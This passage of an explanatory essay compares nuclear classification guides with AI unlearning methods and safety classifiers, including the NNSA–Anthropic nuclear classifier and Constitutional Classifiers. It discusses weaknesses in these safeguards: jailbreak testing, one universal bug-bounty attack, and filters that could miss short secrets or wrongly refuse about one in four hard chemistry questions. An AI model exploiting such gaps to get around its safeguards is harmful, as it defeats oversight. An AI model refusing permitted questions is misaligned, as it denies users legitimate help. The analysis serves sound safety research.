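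### Specifying concepts

Some recent work describes the target in more general terms. *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?* (Jin, Han and Kim, 2026) presents CORE, a system for models that answer questions about pictures. CORE bases refusals on the picture and the instruction together. A language model first writes short descriptions of the visual features and user intentions that belong to each forbidden category. CORE then learns which combinations of these features and intentions should lead to a refusal.

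The researchers tested CORE on 16 tasks in sequence. Twelve came from a safety benchmark that covers six types of content, such as weapons and violence, with ten categories in each. The other four used 80 categories of ordinary images. The researchers measured how often the model refused for the right reason, how often it still answered permitted questions, and how well it did on three general tests. They report that CORE balanced forgetting and retention better than earlier methods.

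After repeated unlearning, models refused users who only wanted to know what was in a picture, because they mistook these requests for restricted ones. This failure, which guide writers would recognise, was part of the motivation. A rule for combinations can in principle permit "What is this object?" and forbid a more dangerous question about the same picture. This comes closer than RMU does to separating a bare fact from its elaboration, since the picture alone no longer determines whether a question is allowed.

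But CORE teaches a model to refuse, which is different from making it behave as if it had never learned the subject. The concept descriptions also come from a language model, and their precision depends on how well it writes them. For a category such as "weapons", someone would still need to decide which statements about a weapon are open.

### A guide topic as training and test data

The Thimble shows what a forget set would need in order to match one entry in a guide. The topic takes two lines. A developer would have to turn it into items like these:

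| Set | Item | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | "The Thimble's yield is 60 kilotons." | States the secret |
| Forget | "The Thimble explodes with the force of sixty thousand tons of TNT." | The same information in substance |
| Forget | "The Thimble is four times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb." | A reader can multiply 15 kilotons by four |
| Retain | "The Thimble's yield is between 1 and 1,000 kilotons." | The public range |
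| Retain | "The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons." | Public history |
| Retain | "Sixty kilotons equals sixty thousand tons of TNT." | Arithmetic |
| Test for forgetting | Is the yield 20, 60, 200 or 600 kilotons? | The model should do no better than chance |
| Test for forgetting | Is the Thimble more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb? | A correct answer narrows the public range |
| Test for keeping | Could the Thimble's yield be 5,000 kilotons? | The public range rules this out |

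The wrong answers in the multiple-choice test have to be within the public range. If one of them were 5,000 kilotons, a model that had correctly retained the range could rule it out and guess correctly a third of the time. The tester might then conclude that the model had also retained some of the secret.

Testing one question at a time would also miss a leak spread over several answers. Someone could find a yield of any whole number of kilotons from 1 to 1,000 with at most ten reliable yes-or-no answers, by asking whether it was above 500, then above 250 or 750, and so on. A reviewer would see that each answer narrows the range. A forget set would need examples of such questions, with no natural point to stop adding them.

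RMU would have particular trouble with this topic. The words "The Thimble's yield is" begin both the first forget item and the first retain item. Models of this type read from left to right, so the activations for these words depend only on the words up to that point and are identical in the two sentences. The forget loss pulls them towards the random target, and the retain loss pulls them back to their original values. If the sentences count equally, the best compromise is:

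$$h = \frac{c\,\mathbf{u} + \alpha\,h_{0}}{1 + \alpha}$$

where h<sub>0</sub> is the original activation. A small α would damage the public sentence along with the secret one, and a large α would protect both. The model has to predict "60" and "between" from the same activation, and RMU has no setting that separates them there. Wikitext would hide this conflict, because a general encyclopedia would contain no sentences about the Thimble's yield, and the public range would simply disappear.

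A file containing the first row of the table would itself be Secret FRD, and so would the answer key for the test. Li and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by testing nearby knowledge instead. But for the Thimble, that knowledge is the public range, which the model is supposed to keep.

### Units, detail and context

A guide directs people and a forget set is input to a training procedure, so the comparison is only an analogy. Both have to specify what should not be revealed, but a guide topic covers a proposition in any wording, and the reviewer recognises the rewordings. A forget set contains particular wordings, and the developer relies on the model to generalise to the others. The losses in virology suggest that the model can generalise much too far.

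A forget set can separate information by level of detail only if its examples have already been sorted that way. The cybersecurity instructions for WMDP called for sorting whole passages. To sort individual sentences, a developer would need pairs like those in the table, each with an open and a secret statement about the same subject. Whoever writes the pairs must know which details are secret, which is the information that a guide records.

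Context is an even harder problem, because a forget set could undermine DOE's "no comment" policy on published secrets. Suppose a model learned the Thimble's yield from a magazine. If the model repeated the number, users would not learn whether the government agreed with it. But if officials with clearances put the magazine's sentence in a forget set, anyone who saw the set could infer that the number was correct. DOE already warns its staff about making lists of publications that contain classified information, and a good nuclear forget set would be such a list.

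Classification also depends on who receives the information. A cleared engineer may read the exact yield, while unlearning removes it for everyone who uses the model. Li and colleagues suggest keeping two models, an unlearned one for the public and the original for approved users such as security professionals and virologists. O'Brien and colleagues propose a single filtered model that retrieves sensitive knowledge from a database, but only for trusted users. Both proposals bring back something like a clearance, which requires checking who the users are.

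### Associations and facts left in the data

The secret about Teacup, the public fluid program in the engineer's memo, was that it was associated with weapon design. A developer cannot protect this secret by putting documents about Teacup in the forget set, because a model should be able to help with fluids. The developer could add the sentence that states the connection instead, but a capable model might infer the connection again from what it retained.

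The experiments provide only indirect evidence about this. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from abstracts in WMDP's biology forget set, choosing questions that non-experts would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. They lacked the facts but could still use them once someone supplied them, for example through a web search.

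This shows that a model can reason with a fact it did not previously know, but not that it can infer a missing fact from scattered pieces, because each abstract contained the answer to its question. A closer test would remove every statement of a conclusion from the training data, leave its premises in separate documents, and ask for the conclusion. For the Thimble, a developer would remove "60 kilotons" but leave one document that compares the warhead with the Hiroshima bomb and another that gives that bomb's yield.

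O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. Models treated this way resisted answering even when they were given the abstract. That would help protect associations, since the model could not easily use the parts. But it would also make the model worse at reading permitted text on the subject, whereas a guide can forbid the sentence about Teacup without restricting the manual.

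### Silence and revision

A reviewer must refer a question that no guide topic covers, but an unlearned model has no equivalent procedure. If a question falls outside the forget and retain sets, the model's answer depends on how the training happened to generalise. This was the case for ordinary virology under RMU, since the retain set barely covered it and nobody decided that the models should lose it.

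The developer may not notice such a case until someone tests for it. DOE's reviewers can also misjudge unlisted information, but their question to headquarters leaves a record, and the answer may become a new guide topic. To get the same benefit, a developer would have to test the model well outside both sets and decide whether the loss in each subject was acceptable.

Guides are also easier to correct than forget sets, since DOE can replace a single page without changing the rest. Jin and colleagues describe how, in repeated unlearning, learning to refuse a new category can overwrite what a model learned about earlier ones, so that it gives refusals that do not fit the question. Adding to a forget set can therefore unintentionally change how the model handles old entries.

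Declassification would require the opposite change. If DOE released the Thimble's exact yield, it could mark the topic unclassified, and reviewers with the new page could then clear the number. A developer would have to teach the fact back to the model or return to an older copy. Some unlearning methods are easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues leave the main model unchanged and train a much smaller one, with 0.6 billion parameters, to write a short instruction that goes in front of each question. Removing the small model restores the main model's original behaviour. With the instruction, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on WMDP biology fell from 88.8 to 35.9 per cent, while its score on a general test fell from 84.7 to 80.6.

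The knowledge is still in the model, though, for anyone who can get around the instruction. Data filtering removes knowledge more permanently than the other methods here, but a developer who filtered out too much has to train the model further or start again. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer cannot correct their copies, much as DOE cannot update a guide held by someone who is not on the distribution list.

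Forget sets also have no fixed review schedule, such as the five-year rule for other agencies' guides. WMDP did shrink early on, from 4,157 questions to 3,668. But researchers were still using its documents to define hazardous knowledge in 2026, and no one has to check whether a paper in the biology set still belongs there. Topics in DOE's own guides have notes on why the information is secret and who made that decision. A paper is in the WMDP biology set because someone used it to write a question, which is a much weaker reason to make a model forget everything in it.

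## Written rules behind AI filters for nuclear weapons questions

Unlike unlearning, which changes a model's knowledge, a filter leaves the model unchanged and checks each conversation, much as a reviewer checks a document. AI developers call this filter a "classifier", meaning a program that sorts text into categories, not an official who applies classification guides. Some developers train their classifiers from written rules, which makes these filters more like a guide topic than a forget set is.

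### The NNSA–Anthropic classifier

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which it had built with DOE's laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The work began with tests of Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA had been checking since April 2024 whether people could misuse Claude for purposes such as developing weapons. Anthropic believed Claude was the first model of its kind to run in a top secret environment.

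Anthropic reports that after a year of these tests, NNSA gave it a list of "nuclear risk indicators" meant to distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and they turned it into a real-time classifier.

NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated hundreds of these, some worrying and some harmless, from example prompts NNSA provided. The total was more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

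In the reported test, the classifier flagged 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were right.

These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful, since missing 5.2 per cent of those would account for the 3.8 per cent of all prompts that were labelled wrongly. A set of 300 would then contain only about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 50 would have about a one in five chance of labelling all 80 correctly. In real use, harmless conversations about nuclear subjects probably far outnumber harmful ones, so even that error rate could produce far more false alarms than true ones.

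It is also unclear how independent the test was. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the artificial prompts as material for both training and testing, while Anthropic describes them only as a test. If Anthropic also used these prompts to train the classifier, the classifier's score on them would be too high.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. It flagged prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. It also flagged harmless conversations about nuclear weapons while the Middle East was in the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as discussions of current events. Anthropic gives no error rates for real traffic.

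Anthropic's account leaves out the indicators, the test prompts and NNSA's reasons for each label, so outsiders cannot check much of this. They also cannot tell whether the classifier follows any boundary in a classification guide. The announced distinction, between weapons development and other nuclear subjects, is based on subject and purpose. The results do not show whether the classifier would treat the Thimble's public yield range differently from its exact yield.

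### Why a developer cannot write the secrets down

A more exact filter, test or forget set would require a list of which nuclear facts are secret. The guides contain this information, but a developer's staff cannot read them without clearances and a need to know. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that held workshops with nuclear experts, describes the result in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). Without realistic information about threats, developers find it hard to design tests for dangerous capabilities or decide how much risk is too much.

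Developers would take a legal risk by compiling a list from books and websites. A precise statement about weapon design might be "born classified", even if its writers worked privately and used only public sources.

The list would also be unreliable, because whoever wrote it could not tell which published claims were accurate, and DOE's "no comment" policy forbids anyone with access to classified information from correcting those claims. A consultant with a clearance might know the right answers, but a list with those corrections would presumably be classified.

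That leaves two practical ways to write a test of an AI model on nuclear weapons. Officials can describe the subject in general terms, as NNSA apparently did with its indicators, and accept a less precise result. Or they can write exact questions and answers, keep them in a secure facility, and test the model there. A White House memorandum of October 2024 directed the Department of Energy (DOE) to work towards both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data. *AI*, a DOE web page on its national security work, states that the department leads the government's nuclear and radiological testing of advanced models through NNSA.

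A secret forget set would be harder to manage than a secret test. Officials can run a test and tell the developer only whether the model passed. A forget set has to be used in training, so the training would have to take place in a secure facility. Before the public could use the finished model, officials would need to decide whether it revealed anything about the set.

Even the result of a secret test can be sensitive, because if NNSA announced that a model had answered a question correctly, it would confirm the answer. This may be one reason system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, give nuclear testing little space. In one of Anthropic's cards, the section on radiological and nuclear risks takes up less than a page, while the biological evaluations take up several. The 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks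 under one heading when it explains Anthropic's decision to release the model. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic specifies the protections it applied against chemical and biological misuse.

### Objections to the project

Axios pointed out in 2025 that the classifier had labelled 5.2 per cent of the harmful test conversations as benign. Anthropic answers that the classifier is an experimental addition to a wider set of safeguards, and that several tools together are more precise than one. The Middle East example supports the second claim for false alarms, but not for missed conversations, because the second tool reviews only what the classifier has flagged.

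The Frontier Model Forum's experts questioned the focus on knowledge itself. They thought a malicious actor's main obstacle was getting nuclear material, and that it was difficult to identify harmful nuclear knowledge apart from threats to facilities. They suggested that strengthening the security of facilities and materials might matter more than focusing on what AI models can do. The Forum's report covers civilian nuclear security and deliberately avoids weapon design, so it does not directly assess the NNSA project. Anthropic's case for the classifier is that a model might give users dangerous technical knowledge. A developer can act on that risk, but it cannot secure nuclear material.

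The project also depends on good relations between Anthropic and the government. Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. The dispute was over the company's limits on military uses of Claude. An NNSA spokesperson said DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology, but did not say what would happen to the classifier. If the cooperation ended, Anthropic could keep using the indicators but might not learn when officials changed their minds about one.

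### Lists of permitted and prohibited content

Anthropic has published more about another filter, whose rules its own researchers wrote. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a "constitution", which consists of a list of permitted content and a list of prohibited content in ordinary language. They turn it into a filter in four steps:

1. A language model without the usual safety training writes questions that cover the categories on the lists, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
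2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. The researchers translate and reword the examples to make them more varied.
4. They train one classifier to judge users' questions and another to judge the model's answers, adding ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms.

The second classifier scores an answer after every token, so it can stop the answer partway through. Testers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, but nobody submitted a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty programme had produced one attack that worked across many questions.

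The published example of such rules covers chemical weapons. It prohibits conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The rules can refer to that schedule because it is a public international list. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be the topics in DOE's classification guides, which the public cannot read.

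The permitted list mattered as much as the prohibited one. When Sharma and colleagues trained the classifiers without examples from the permitted list but kept the pool of ordinary harmless text, robustness fell sharply. They think the examples help the classifier learn the boundary between permitted and prohibited content. They could also reduce false alarms by finding harmless subjects that an earlier version had refused and adding them to the list.

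### Refusals of harmless requests

The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, so the team expanded the permitted list, reset the thresholds and trained again. The table gives the results, along with those of a successor that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested on a month of traffic. MMLU is the general exam used in the unlearning experiments, and GPQA is a set of much harder science questions.

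| Filter | Rules | Tested on | Refused, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude traffic | About 44 |
| Improved version | Same four kinds of weapon | Claude traffic | About 1.74 |
| Improved version | Chemical weapons | 5,000 Claude conversations | 0.38 more than without the filter |
| Improved version | Chemical weapons | 1,000 user conversations about chemistry | 3.4 more than without the filter |
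| Improved version | Chemical weapons | MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50 |
| Improved version | Chemical weapons | GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05 |
| Older design, rebuilt in 2026 | Same four kinds of weapon | Claude traffic | 0.073 |
| Successor | Same four kinds of weapon | Claude traffic | 0.050 |

The often-quoted increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals is an average over all subjects, most of which have nothing to do with chemistry. On hard chemistry questions, the same filter wrongly refused about one in four. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. A nuclear filter could have the same problem. If only a few conversations in a million concerned weapons physics, it could refuse all of them and barely change the average.

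Cunningham and colleagues compare the successor's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the older design's 0.38 per cent. But their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of the drop did not come from the new design. More lenient thresholds are a likelier cause. The successor's clearer advantage is that it adds only 3.5 per cent as much computing as the rebuilt version does.

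It works in two stages to save computing. A simple program called a probe reads the guarded model's activations and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues mention that OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, starting with a fast program that only checks whether the content is about biology. Authors at Los Alamos first ask much the same question about a document's subject.

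### Waiting for the secret word

The unlearning method RMU could not separate the Thimble's exact yield from its public range when both sentences began with the same words. Cunningham and colleagues faced a similar problem with harmless openings and solved it with this loss for the probe:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t} w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

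The label y is 1 if the whole exchange is harmful and 0 otherwise. z̄<sub>t</sub> is the probe's score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and σ converts it to a probability. L<sub>BCE</sub> measures how far that probability is from the label. The weights w<sub>t</sub> are largest where the score is highest, and τ controls how concentrated they are on those tokens.

Training therefore penalizes the probe only slightly for giving the shared opening a low score in a harmful exchange, as long as the score rises later, but heavily for a high score anywhere in a harmless one. The probe learns to keep its score low until the words that distinguish the two exchanges appear, which RMU cannot do.

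The averaging might still miss a secret as short as "60". It is meant to stop one token with a misleadingly high score from triggering a refusal, so the probe would have to keep giving high scores to the words after the number. The experiments did not measure this kind of precision. They graded an answer by how many items it matched on a list of technical details, and a single figure would add almost nothing to the score, even if it was the only classified fact in the answer.

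### How the lists differ from paired topics

| | Paired topic on nuclear weapons | Lists for chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted side | A fact about the same subject as the secret | Mostly other subjects, such as cooking or batteries |
| Prohibited side | Details, exact figures or connections | Activities, such as producing a listed chemical |
| Who applies it | A reviewer with a guide | A classifier trained on examples |
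| If no entry applies | The reviewer refers the question | The classifier still gives a score |
| After a change | DOE replaces the page | The developer generates new examples and trains again |

One permitted entry, "very basic or vague information" about chemical weapons, does depend on the level of detail. It roughly corresponds to the bare fact and general description in the paired list. It has the same weakness as "without elaboration", because it doesn't define how much detail is too much. In practice, the training examples that a language model writes set the limit, and there is no rule that anyone could look up.

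The rules in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available multilingual filter, look more like pairs. Each rule lists what to block and which legitimate uses of the same subject to allow, such as journalism, legal discussion, defensive analysis or high-level education. Most of these exceptions depend on the purpose of the conversation, while a topic in a classification guide generally applies whatever the purpose. The Thimble's exact yield would be just as classified in a journalist's article as in an engineer's memo.

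Developers could use the paired list's form more directly. A rule might permit the three published yield ranges for a weapon in the stockpile and prohibit any narrower range or exact figure. Like a "b" entry, the rule names a kind of information without giving any, so writing it need not reveal a secret. The training examples could also be fictional. A language model could invent a hundred warheads and give each a random yield, and the filter could learn to block exact yields without training on any real ones.

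This avoids much of the legal difficulty with forget sets and suits the "no comment" policy, because a filter that blocked every exact yield, true or false, would not confirm any of them. But it would also block figures the government has released, such as the yields of the Pacific tests, unless the developer listed them as exceptions.

The same approach would work less well for Teacup. A filter would have to block every claim that a public program is useful for weapon design, including wrong guesses by people with no inside knowledge, to avoid singling out Teacup. A reviewer can leave such guesses alone because the policy restricts only people with access to the secret, but a filter cannot detect whether a user has ever held a clearance.
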